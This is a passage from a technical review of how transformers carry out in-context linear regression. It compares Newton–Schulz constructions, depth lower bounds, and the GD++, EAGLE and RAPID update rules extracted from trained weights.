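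Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax attention. Their network has one setup layer, one two-head layer that it reuses for every iteration, and two readout layers. It only approximates Newton–Schulz, but the error becomes arbitrarily small as the softmax temperature rises. At a high temperature the attention weights are nearly equal, and the small differences between them are almost proportional to the scores. Two heads with opposite signs can cancel the equal part and keep the differences, much as linear attention would. But the useful signal shrinks as the temperature rises, so rounding errors limit how high the temperature can usefully go in a real network.

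Giannou and colleagues also construct a network for logistic regression, where every step of Newton's method needs a new Hessian and a new inverse. To reach a final error of ε, the network needs a width that grows as 1/ε⁸ and, by their count, log log(1/ε) layers. The eighth power follows from their detailed theorem, in which a width of order 1/ε⁴ gives an error of ε in each step but a final error of order √ε. The theorem also implies a somewhat greater depth than they give, because each Newton step takes 11 + 2k layers and k itself grows with log log(1/ε). The total number of layers therefore grows as the square of log log(1/ε).

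The construction needs a large width because its feed-forward layers must approximate exponentials, products and a square root. For ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε⁸ is 10¹⁶, while Giannou and colleagues trained their own logistic regression models with only 32 numbers per hidden state. Those models must have learned a method that either needs far less width than the construction or is far less accurate.

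### How fast the polynomial degree can grow

For linear attention, it is possible to work out a limit on what each layer adds. A layer multiplies three hidden states together, the query, the key and the value. Suppose that these are Axₜ, Bxⱼ and Cxⱼ, where A, B and C are polynomials in S of degree at most m. The sum over the examples is then

∑ⱼ Cxⱼ(Bxⱼ · Axₜ) = CSBAxₜ

The three polynomials together contribute a degree of up to 3m, and the sum adds one more factor of S, so the new degree is at most 3m + 1. Starting from the raw inputs, where m = 0, this limit is 1, 4, 13 and 40 after one to four layers, and (3ᴸ − 1)/2 after L layers. The same limit holds for the error polynomial q if the network combines the labels linearly. Adding heads gives the layer more terms to combine but doesn't raise the limit on their degree.

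GD adds only one degree per layer because its queries and keys are always the original inputs. The Newton–Schulz layer of Fu and colleagues roughly doubles the degree because it transforms the keys and values but keeps the original input as the query. A third-order iteration contains the product MSMSM, which has two new factors of S, so it does not fit into one layer of linear attention. The table compares the highest degrees of q, excluding the layers that Newton–Schulz needs for set-up and readout.

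| Layers | GD, one step per layer | Newton–Schulz from αI, one iteration per layer | Limit for linear attention |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 364 |
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 265,720 |

Gatmiry and colleagues prove matching lower bounds on depth for networks with linear or ReLU attention and no feed-forward layers. These networks need at least on the order of √κ layers if the inputs stay fixed from layer to layer, and log κ if the network can transform them.

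The reason is clearest for linear attention. Multiplying every example input and label by the same factor γ multiplies S by γ² but doesn't change the hidden rule, so the right answer stays the same. The network's output is a polynomial in γ² that equals zero at γ = 0. This polynomial needs a degree of order √κ to stay close to the right answer as γ² ranges from 1 to κ. A network that adds one degree per layer therefore needs about √κ layers, while one that triples the degree at each layer could need only about ½ log₃ κ. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the construction of Fu and colleagues achieves this logarithmic rate and is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

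In *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes*, Young (2026) obtains the √κ rate for neural processes, which predict a function from scattered observations. The result holds when the attention weights depend only on where the observations lie. Young also claims that adaptive attention cannot beat this rate, which appears to contradict the logarithmic constructions. The proof sketch sets all labels to zero and treats the network as a polynomial in a single attention matrix. But in the Newton–Schulz constructions, the attention scores change from layer to layer even when every label is zero, because they depend on the transformed inputs. The broader claim probably needs an extra assumption that rules out such networks.

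### Three iterations per layer

Since k Newton–Schulz iterations from αI give degree 2ᵏ, tripling the degree is equivalent to about 1.6 iterations (log₂ 3). That is about half of the three iterations per middle layer that Fu and colleagues measured, so the trained model at first appears to exceed the limit for linear attention.

Part of the gap comes from the starting matrix. Fu and colleagues compared the layers with iterations that start from αS, which progress more slowly than iterations that start from αI. Roughly, m GD steps solve for the directions with eigenvalues above λmax/m, while k iterations from αS solve for those above λmax/2^(k/2). The two methods therefore cover the same directions when k = 2 log₂ m. If each layer triples the equivalent number of GD steps, the equivalent k rises by 2 log₂ 3, or about 3.2, per layer, which agrees with the measured slope.

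This explanation applies only while some directions remain unsolved. Afterwards, each iteration squares the remaining error whichever start is used, and tripling is again equivalent to 1.6 iterations. When κ = 34, the change comes after about ten iterations from αS, a point the trained model matches around layer 6. On prompts with about 20 examples, where κ is typically in the thousands, the change comes after more than 20 iterations.

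The limit also applies to the degree of the polynomial and not to its error, and Newton–Schulz uses its high degree inefficiently. Suppose that the feed-forward network in the construction multiplied by 2b instead of 2. The residual R = I − TS would then become

bR² + (1 − b)I

With b = 1, this is the usual squaring. Because the Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T₂ₙ = 2Tₙ² − 1, a suitable b in each layer instead produces the optimal polynomial of twice the degree. When κ = 100 and the iteration starts from αI with α = 2/(λmax + λmin), the multipliers are 3.85, 3.49, 2.77, 2.16, 2.01 and 2.00. These six iterations leave at most 0.0005% of the error in any direction, whereas six ordinary iterations from the same start leave 28% in the slowest direction.

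The multipliers depend only on the range of eigenvalues, so training could store them in the weights if that range is similar in all prompts. Fu and colleagues note that rescaling the value matrices or the feed-forward layers produces other combinations of powers of S. Their construction therefore describes a family of methods that includes Newton–Schulz.

An optimal polynomial of degree D solves the directions with eigenvalues above roughly λmax/D², so doubling its degree has the same effect as quadrupling the number of GD steps. The next table lists how many Newton–Schulz iterations each of four kinds of layer is equivalent to while some directions are still unsolved.

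| Effect of one layer | Equivalent GD steps grow by a factor of | Iterations from αI | Iterations from αS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Newton–Schulz, degree doubles | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Degree triples, same type of polynomial | 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Optimal polynomial, degree doubles | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal polynomial, degree triples | 9 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

The last row is an upper limit that a real network may not reach, since stacked layers cannot produce every polynomial of a given degree. But the third row only requires changing the multipliers in Fu and colleagues' layer, and each such layer would count as four iterations when compared with iterations from αS. A measured slope of three is therefore compatible with one Newton-like update per layer.

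The GD step counts support a similar reading and don't depend on a starting matrix. On the data with κ(Σ) = 100, the number of GD steps that best matches each layer grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.1 per layer between layers 4 and 7.

### Softmax and feed-forward layers

The limit on polynomial degree does not apply to the GPT-2 model that Fu and colleagues trained, because its attention uses softmax. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, and neither operation produces a polynomial of limited degree.

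With long prompts, softmax attention may have little advantage over linear attention. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, their softmax-weighted average for a query q approaches Σq as the number of examples grows, as does the output of linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares the two on in-context regression with an infinitely long prompt. Forty examples in 20 dimensions are probably too few for this approximation to be accurate, so the trained model could still benefit from softmax.

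Feed-forward layers remove the need for depth if they are wide enough. Young notes that the least-squares solution depends on the examples only through S and Xᵀy, which together contain d(d + 3)/2 distinct numbers. A network could compute the products for each example, average them with attention, and approximate the solution with one very wide feed-forward layer, without iterating.

For d = 20, this requires 230 numbers at one position. These would just fit in the main model, whose 9.5 million weights imply hidden states of about 256 numbers, but not in the 32- and 64-wide models. Approximating the solution of a 20 × 20 linear system in a single layer would probably take far more units than any of these models have. Still, the known lower bounds do not give a minimum depth for the models in the experiments.

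### From existence to training

These constructions show that a network with a dozen layers of vectors can, in principle, perform a sequence of matrix products, which was reasonable to doubt before. Fu and colleagues also write that their theorem implies a log log(1/ε) convergence rate for transformers, consistent with their experiments. But the theorem gives this rate only for specially chosen weights, which training may not find.

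An experiment by Gao and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a looped model with one set-up layer, one reused layer and one readout layer on noiseless regression with up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. With few loops, the model was more accurate than GD or Newton–Schulz run for the same number of iterations. With more, the error of Newton–Schulz fell to machine precision, while the model's stayed near 10⁻³. The model had been trained with up to 20 loops, and at κ = 34, twenty exact Newton–Schulz iterations from αS would leave essentially no error.

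Their theorem doesn't quite cover this model, which used causal attention and had one fewer readout layer than the construction. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to limited training data and imperfect optimisation. On a related task, where the labels were linear in a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs, models trained with up to 20 loops became more accurate as they ran for longer, until their error levelled off. The models had evidently learned an iteration that converges, but both GD and Newton–Schulz would behave this way.

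## Update rules read from the trained weights

Different algorithms can converge at the same rate, so the rate alone cannot identify which one a transformer uses. For example, Newton–Schulz converges at second order, and so does a rule that takes gradient steps on the labels while improving the conditioning of the inputs. Their error curves can look similar, even though they store different quantities and update them differently. The trained weights can show which quantities a layer changes and how.

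Update rules are easiest to read from the weights of a linear attention layer. These weights affect the layer's output only through two matrix products. The product of the query and key matrices sets the scores, and the product of the value and output matrices sets what the layer adds to each hidden state. If training makes both products nearly diagonal, the layer reduces to a short formula. Researchers can then put the simplified matrices back into the network and check whether its predictions change.

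### GD++ and how it improves conditioning

GD++ is the rule that von Oswald and colleagues found to match their deeper linear-attention models when plain GD did not. Each layer updates every example by

xᵢ ← (I + ωS)xᵢ

yᵢ ← yᵢ + ω′(∑ⱼ yⱼxⱼ) · xᵢ

where S is the Gram matrix of the inputs as they stand at that layer. The numbers ω and ω′ are negative and can differ between layers, and both lines use the old values on the right. The second line is the usual gradient step on the labels. The first line changes the inputs. A single attention head can do both, because the score xⱼ · xᵢ multiplies the whole token (xⱼ, yⱼ), and the sum of xⱼ(xⱼ · xᵢ) is Sxᵢ. The new input goes through the same updates, starting from a label of zero, and the prediction is its final label with the sign reversed.

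Since S contains the inputs twice, the first line turns an eigenvalue λ of S into

λ(1 + ωλ)²

Suppose that S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so κ = 10, and that ω = −1/3. One layer shrinks the large eigenvalue to 4/9 (0.444) but the small one only to 0.093, which reduces κ to 4.8. The inputs are now smaller overall, so the next layer needs larger steps to have the same relative effect.

The table continues this example with ω = −1/(3λmax) and ω′ = −1/λmax, where λmax is the current largest eigenvalue. The label step multiplies the error in the slow direction by 1 − 1/κ, a factor that shrinks as κ approaches 1.

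| Layers completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| κ after the layer | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.005 | 1.00002 |
| Error left by GD++ | 90% | 71% | 42% | 13% | 1.1% | 0.005% |
| Error left by GD, step 1/λmax | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% | 53% |

With these step sizes, GD++ needs 9 layers to reduce the error in the slowest direction to 10⁻³ when κ = 100, and 15 when κ = 10,000. Newton–Schulz started from αI needs 10 and 17 iterations, so a plot of error against depth would hardly distinguish the two methods.

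### The second-order rate

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proves that, with suitable step sizes, GD++ reaches error ε in a number of layers that grows as log κ + log log(1/ε). For simplicity, the proof assumes that every layer but the last transforms the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. The last layer takes one gradient step, which is nearly exact once all eigenvalues are nearly equal.

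The argument depends on the choice ω = −1/(3λmax). While κ is large, each layer shrinks the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 4/9 and hardly changes the smallest, so κ falls by a factor of about 2.25 per layer. This phase takes a number of layers proportional to log κ. Convergence becomes much faster once κ is close to 1, because the curve λ(1 + ωλ)² is flat at λmax and eigenvalues slightly below the largest become almost equal to it. If κ is 1 + δ for small δ, the next layer reduces it to about 1 + ¾δ², and this repeated squaring gives the log log(1/ε) term.

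The theorem shows that good step sizes exist. The same paper reports evidence that training finds them, from separate models trained at each depth on noiseless problems with 20 examples in ten dimensions. One group of models could learn only the two numbers ω and ω′ in each layer, while another had unrestricted weight matrices. The table gives their losses as fractions of the label variance. This conversion assumes that the reported losses include the customary factor of ½, because the one-layer loss is half of what a tuned gradient step should leave. The last row is the large-matrix estimate for GD with the best fixed schedule.

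| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained, GD++ only | 35% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.002% | under 0.00001% |
| Trained, unrestricted | 35% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.003% | under 0.00001% |
| GD, best schedule | 33% | 14% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

These losses rule out one gradient step per layer with fixed inputs, even with the best possible step-size schedule. Between two and four layers, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each added layer, as expected of a second-order method. The unrestricted models did little or no better than the restricted ones, so GD++ is close to the best method that training found on this task.

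The trained models also did far better than the proof's step sizes would allow. With κ near 34, a typical estimate for these prompts, four layers with those step sizes would leave about 56% of the error in the slowest direction. Training adjusted the step sizes to the eigenvalues in the training data, so the theorem explains the kind of convergence but not the accuracy of these small models.

Linear attention can learn a richer rule than GD++ when the noise level varies across prompts. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* also trained models on prompts whose unknown noise level varied between 0 and 5. Seven-layer models restricted to GD++ had an excess loss of 0.344 over ideal ridge regression, close to the 0.365 of ridge regression with one fixed noise estimate. Unrestricted models reached 0.047. One of the extra terms in their rule rescales each label by an amount that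 depends on the sum of the squared labels, which makes the prediction nonlinear in the labels. With GD and Newton–Schulz, the prediction is linear in the labels. The rule read from a model's weights can therefore change with its training distribution.

### Preconditioned gradient descent as a learned solution

"Preconditioned gradient descent" can refer to two quite different rules, and Ahn and colleagues analyse both. They look for critical points of the training objective, where its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Training can stop at such a point even if it isn't the global minimum.

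When linear attention can change the labels but not the inputs, each layer takes a gradient step multiplied by a matrix stored in the weights. If the inputs have covariance Σ and the hidden weight vectors have covariance Σ⁻¹, the gradient of the training objective can be made arbitrarily small using weights in which every stored matrix is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, although it may never reach exactly zero. This preconditioner is the same for every prompt, so the method still converges at a first-order rate on each one.

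When the layers can also transform the inputs, some critical points combine this fixed preconditioner with a GD++-like transformation. For Σ = I, the result is exactly GD++. The network computes the transformation from the prompt's examples, so it can adapt to each S without changing its weights.

Ahn and colleagues tested both cases by training three-layer models in five dimensions, with a covariance Σ whose eigenvalues ranged from 0.0625 to 1. In both cases, the stored preconditioners converged towards multiples of Σ⁻¹. In the less restricted models, the matrices that transform the inputs converged towards multiples of the identity, and the gradient steps grew from layer to layer. GD++ requires growing steps because each layer shrinks the inputs. The loss approached zero in both experiments, so these solutions may be globally optimal.

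The theorems give no convergence rate, however, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the objective can have other critical points. Their work shows that training can arrive at GD++. The second-order rate comes from the later analysis of how GD++ changes the eigenvalues. Citing their work as evidence that transformers learn a first-order method would be correct only for the models with fixed inputs.

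### EAGLE, a rule extracted from matrix completion

In 2025, Lutz and colleagues extracted the same kind of rule from models trained on a broader task. They generated matrices of rank ten, divided each into four blocks, and hid one:

A, C (top row); B, ? (bottom row)

Because of the low rank, the visible blocks determine the missing one, which equals BA⁺C. In the special case of linear regression, A holds the example inputs, C their labels and B the new input, and the missing entry is the least-squares prediction. The matrices were 20 × 20, with an 18 × 18 block A, and had condition numbers of about 10³. Their Gram matrices have the squares of these condition numbers, about 10⁶. Half of the training matrices contained noise.

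To extract the rule, Lutz and colleagues first reduced the number of attention heads per layer from eight to one, which hardly changed the test error. They then set small entries of the weight products to zero and replaced the remaining ones with a few shared values. What remained was almost diagonal, with three numbers per layer. Written for regression, each layer performs

X ← X(I − (η/λmax)S)

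y ← y − (γ/λmax)XXᵀy

and updates the new input and its prediction in the corresponding way. They call this rule EAGLE. With a single missing entry it is GD++, with ω = −η/λmax and ω′ = −γ/λmax. The new finding is that one pair of constants, η and γ, describes all layers, because the learned step sizes grow as the inputs shrink. The pattern recurred in ten training runs.

The test compares the extracted algorithm's entire hidden states with the transformer's, which is stricter than comparing final errors. Over four layers, the mean squared difference stayed below 6 × 10⁻⁴ per entry. This is a close match, since the entries of the original matrices have a variance of about 0.1, but the mismatch matters more in later layers, where the inputs are smaller. Further simplifying the algorithm by fixing the ratio of γ to η at 1.92 changed the predictions by a mean square of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with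 the transformer's own error of about 10⁻³.

The same rule, EAGLE, appeared when the researchers gave each attention head access to only one part of the data, as if the parts were on separate machines. It also appeared when they limited the queries and keys to five dimensions, where the layers learned to apply the rule to what looked like random projections of the inputs. Both restrictions change how the rule converges. With data split between machines, the iteration count generally grows with log(1/ε) instead of log log(1/ε), because each machine can improve only the conditioning of its own part. A first-order error curve would not rule out EAGLE in that setting, but researchers can identify it directly from the weights.

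### The gap between the learned constants and the theorem

Lutz and colleagues prove a second-order rate for EAGLE on undivided data, with label updates at every layer. Their proof uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the step sizes in the worked example above. In the trained weights, η is about 1 and γ is about 1.9.

Part of the difference arises because a fixed weight cannot adapt to each prompt's λmax. Training tuned the weight to the largest eigenvalue that typically occurred in a batch of 1,024 problems. If a prompt's largest eigenvalue is half of that maximum, its effective constants are about 0.5 and 0.95. In the earlier example, these constants would reduce κ from 10 to 2.8 in one layer, compared with 4.8 for the constants in the proof.

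Larger steps are also risky. The proof requires η ≤ 1/3 so that the eigenvalues stay in order. With η = 1, an eigenvalue at the batch maximum drops to zero, so later layers can no longer correct the error in that direction. Gradient steps diverge beyond γ = 2, and γ = 1.9 is just below that limit, so a prompt with an unusually large eigenvalue can make the error grow. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss, which they attribute to such prompts.

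The second-order guarantee and the large-scale tests thus both apply to an idealised version of the learned rule. In the tests, EAGLE ran as an ordinary algorithm on 240 × 240 matrices, estimated λmax separately for each problem, and used the constants from the proof. At a condition number of 10⁴, it needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient, although each iteration involved full matrix products. These tests support the theorem, but a transformer with fixed weights and a few layers cannot reproduce their conditions.

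### A softmax model with a different rule

Softmax attention is harder to simplify because each score affects the weights of all the examples. In 2026, Lutz and colleagues trained softmax models with 1 to 30 layers on systems of 15 equations. Each layer had one attention head and no feed-forward network, and each token contained an input and its label.

The researchers also changed the architecture to make the weights easier to read. Every layer randomly rotated the data before applying attention, then rotated the result back. One rotation mixed the coordinates of the inputs, and another mixed the examples. Neither changes the solution of the equations. But a rule that relies on a particular coordinate system cannot work if that system changes at every layer, which should push training toward weights that treat all directions alike. The rotations were applied during training as well as analysis,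 so the model was not a standard transformer.

On individual test problems, the errors of the 30-layer models correlated at about 0.8 with those of independently trained transformers, and below 0.5 with those of GD or conjugate gradient run for the same number of iterations. As depth increased, the models' response in each direction approached 1/λ, as exact least squares requires, even in the weak directions, where the eigenvalue λ is small.

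Two numbers per layer, γ and α, were enough to approximate the weights. With the rotations left out for readability, the rule is

X ← CX and y ← Cy, where C = I + α softmax(γXXᵀ)

Unlike GD++, this rule applies the same transformation to the labels as to the inputs, so y = Xw still holds with the original w. GD++ subtracts the current prediction from the labels, so they shrink towards zero as the prediction improves.

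Each layer adds a combination of the example inputs to the new input, and adds the same combination of their labels to the new input's label slot. The slot therefore holds w times the part of the new input that has been removed, with the sign reversed, and this gives the prediction. The prediction error equals w times the part that remains, so the prediction would be exact if the layers could reduce the new input to zero. This calculation requires no explicit estimate of w.

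The median condition number of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. It sometimes rose again near the end, understandably, because the training objective rewarded only the final prediction. Layers usually lowered the condition number when α and γ had opposite signs and α was between −1 and 1. About 80% of layers met both criteria, and the median layer among them lowered the condition number on 95.5% of test problems.

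Replacing all the learned matrices with the two-number version gave predictions that matched the original model's with an R² above 0.98. It changed the mean squared error by 0.0064, with a label variance of 1. This is good evidence that the simplified rule captures most of the computation, but weaker evidence about the last stage of convergence, because a change of that size is large compared with the errors that distinguish a second-order method near the solution.

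### RAPID and its convergence rate

Lutz and colleagues turned the conditioning part of this rule into an algorithm called RAPID. At each step, it mixes the coordinates of a matrix at random, finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, and adds a small multiple of the corresponding row. It then makes the matching change to the columns. The softmax in the trained model makes a similar but less sharp selection, since a negative γ gives small entries more weight. The researchers chose to keep only one entry per row to save computation.

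RAPID works on matrices very unlike those in training. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with initial condition numbers of about 10⁴, 500 RAPID steps reduced the condition number to between about 5 and 6. Conjugate gradient then needed 10 to 18 iterations, down from 128 to 373, to reach a relative residual of 0.002. On 31 matrices from practical applications, the average number of iterations fell from 266 to 41. These counts exclude the computation for the RAPID steps, and a fair comparison of running times remains to be done.

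The theoretical guarantee does not show that RAPID is a second-order solver. For an idealised version, the expected number of steps to reduce the condition number κ to 2 or below grows as the log of its initial value, multiplied by the dimension d and some logarithmic factors. By comparison, conjugate gradient solves the whole problem in at most d steps in exact arithmetic. The theorem also covers only the reduction to a fixed condition number, and not the final phase of repeated squaring that gives GD++ its log log(1/ε) term. The softmax extraction therefore supports the idea that transformers improve conditioning during the forward pass, but not a second-order rate for softmax transformers.

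The algorithm also depends on random rotations, which the designers built into the network. RAPID needs them because a matrix may have few useful small entries in its original coordinates, and each rotation exposes others. The network learned how to use attention between the rotations, and a standard softmax model may learn something else.

### Gradient descent or Newton?

The linear-attention rule has been described in three ways. Von Oswald and colleagues present it as an improved form of gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues instead call it a Newton–Schulz conditioning loop wrapped around direct prediction. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* describes it as gradient descent with a preconditioner that makes it second-order, and offers this as a plausible explanation of what Fu and colleagues observed.

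Gradient descent optimises a parameter, whereas the transformer only transforms data and never received a weight vector as a training target. This difference is a weak objection to the gradient-descent label, because Lutz and colleagues show that EAGLE can be rewritten as updates to a weight vector that produces identical predictions. Each update is a gradient step on the squared error for the transformed data. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proves that the prediction of any linear-attention model after each layer is a weight vector times the new input, so a hidden parameter is always available, whatever the algorithm.

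The stronger objection concerns speed. Plain GD leaves the inputs alone, and its slow progress on ill-conditioned problems follows from that. In GD++, most of the acceleration comes from the line that changes the inputs. If the constants are those of the proof and the input matrix is rescaled after each layer so that its largest singular value is 1, that line becomes

X ← ½X(3I − XᵀX)

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration, but a different one from M ← 2M − MSM. It moves every nonzero singular value towards 1. For example, a singular value of 0.3 becomes 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996 in five steps. The accumulated transformation of the inputs approaches a multiple of S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of S. This transformation enters the prediction twice, once through the examples and once through the new input, and the two copies together provide the inverse used in least squares.

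Von Oswald and colleagues had already noticed the connection with inversion. They compare the input transformation to a heavily truncated Neumann series, the expansion

S⁻¹ = α(I + (I − αS) + (I − αS)² + …)

Stopping after two terms gives α(2I − αS), which has the same form as I + ωS up to scale. One step of M ← 2M − MSM from M = αI gives exactly the same matrix. Both sides thus accept the same algebra and disagree about which half of the rule should determine its name.

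Those two lines determine the predictions after every layer, the rate and the behaviour on new data, whatever the method is called. But the name can lead readers to wrong conclusions. A reader who sees "gradient descent" may expect the number of layers to grow at least as √κ, which is wrong for GD++. A reader who sees "Newton" may think the trained weights confirm the construction by Fu and colleagues, which is also wrong because that construction leaves the regression labels unchanged until its final layers.

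GD++ is evidence for Fu and colleagues' broader claim because it is a second-order method that models have been shown to learn through ordinary training. It also updates the labels in every layer, which explains how predictions can improve gradually at a second-order rate. But this evidence comes from models with linear attention, not the GPT-2-style model that the claim is about.

### What an extraction from the GPT-2-style model would require

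None of the extractions described here used a model like that of Fu and colleagues. The linear-attention networks have no softmax, layer normalisation or feed-forward networks, and the 2026 model has only softmax. All of these models receive each input and its label in a single token and make one prediction per prompt. The model of Fu and colleagues has all three components, eight heads per layer, and separate tokens for inputs and labels, so two matrix products no longer determine what one of its layers does.

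Causal attention is as much of an obstacle to GD++ as to the Newton–Schulz construction, because each position would transform its input with a different Gram matrix. The exact GD++ rule therefore does not carry over directly, though a causal model could still learn an approximation of it.

Measuring the condition number of the stored inputs at each layer would be a useful first step, because the candidate algorithms would produce different results. The condition number stays constant under plain GD, or GD with a fixed preconditioner, and falls towards 1 under GD++. In the construction of Fu and colleagues, the transformed copies Txⱼ have the Gram matrix TST, which approaches S⁻¹ as T approaches S⁻¹, and S⁻¹ has the same condition number as S. To take these measurements, researchers would have to find the hidden-state directions that store the inputs and account for the different number of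 examples visible at each position.

A fall in the condition number would show that the inputs become better conditioned, but not that the model uses them. To establish an update rule, researchers would also have to replace the trained layers with the proposed rule and reproduce the hidden states, as in the linear-attention work. Prompts with small eigenvalues would be the most informative, because GD, GD++ and Newton–Schulz differ most there and a proposed rule can fail completely on them despite a high average R².
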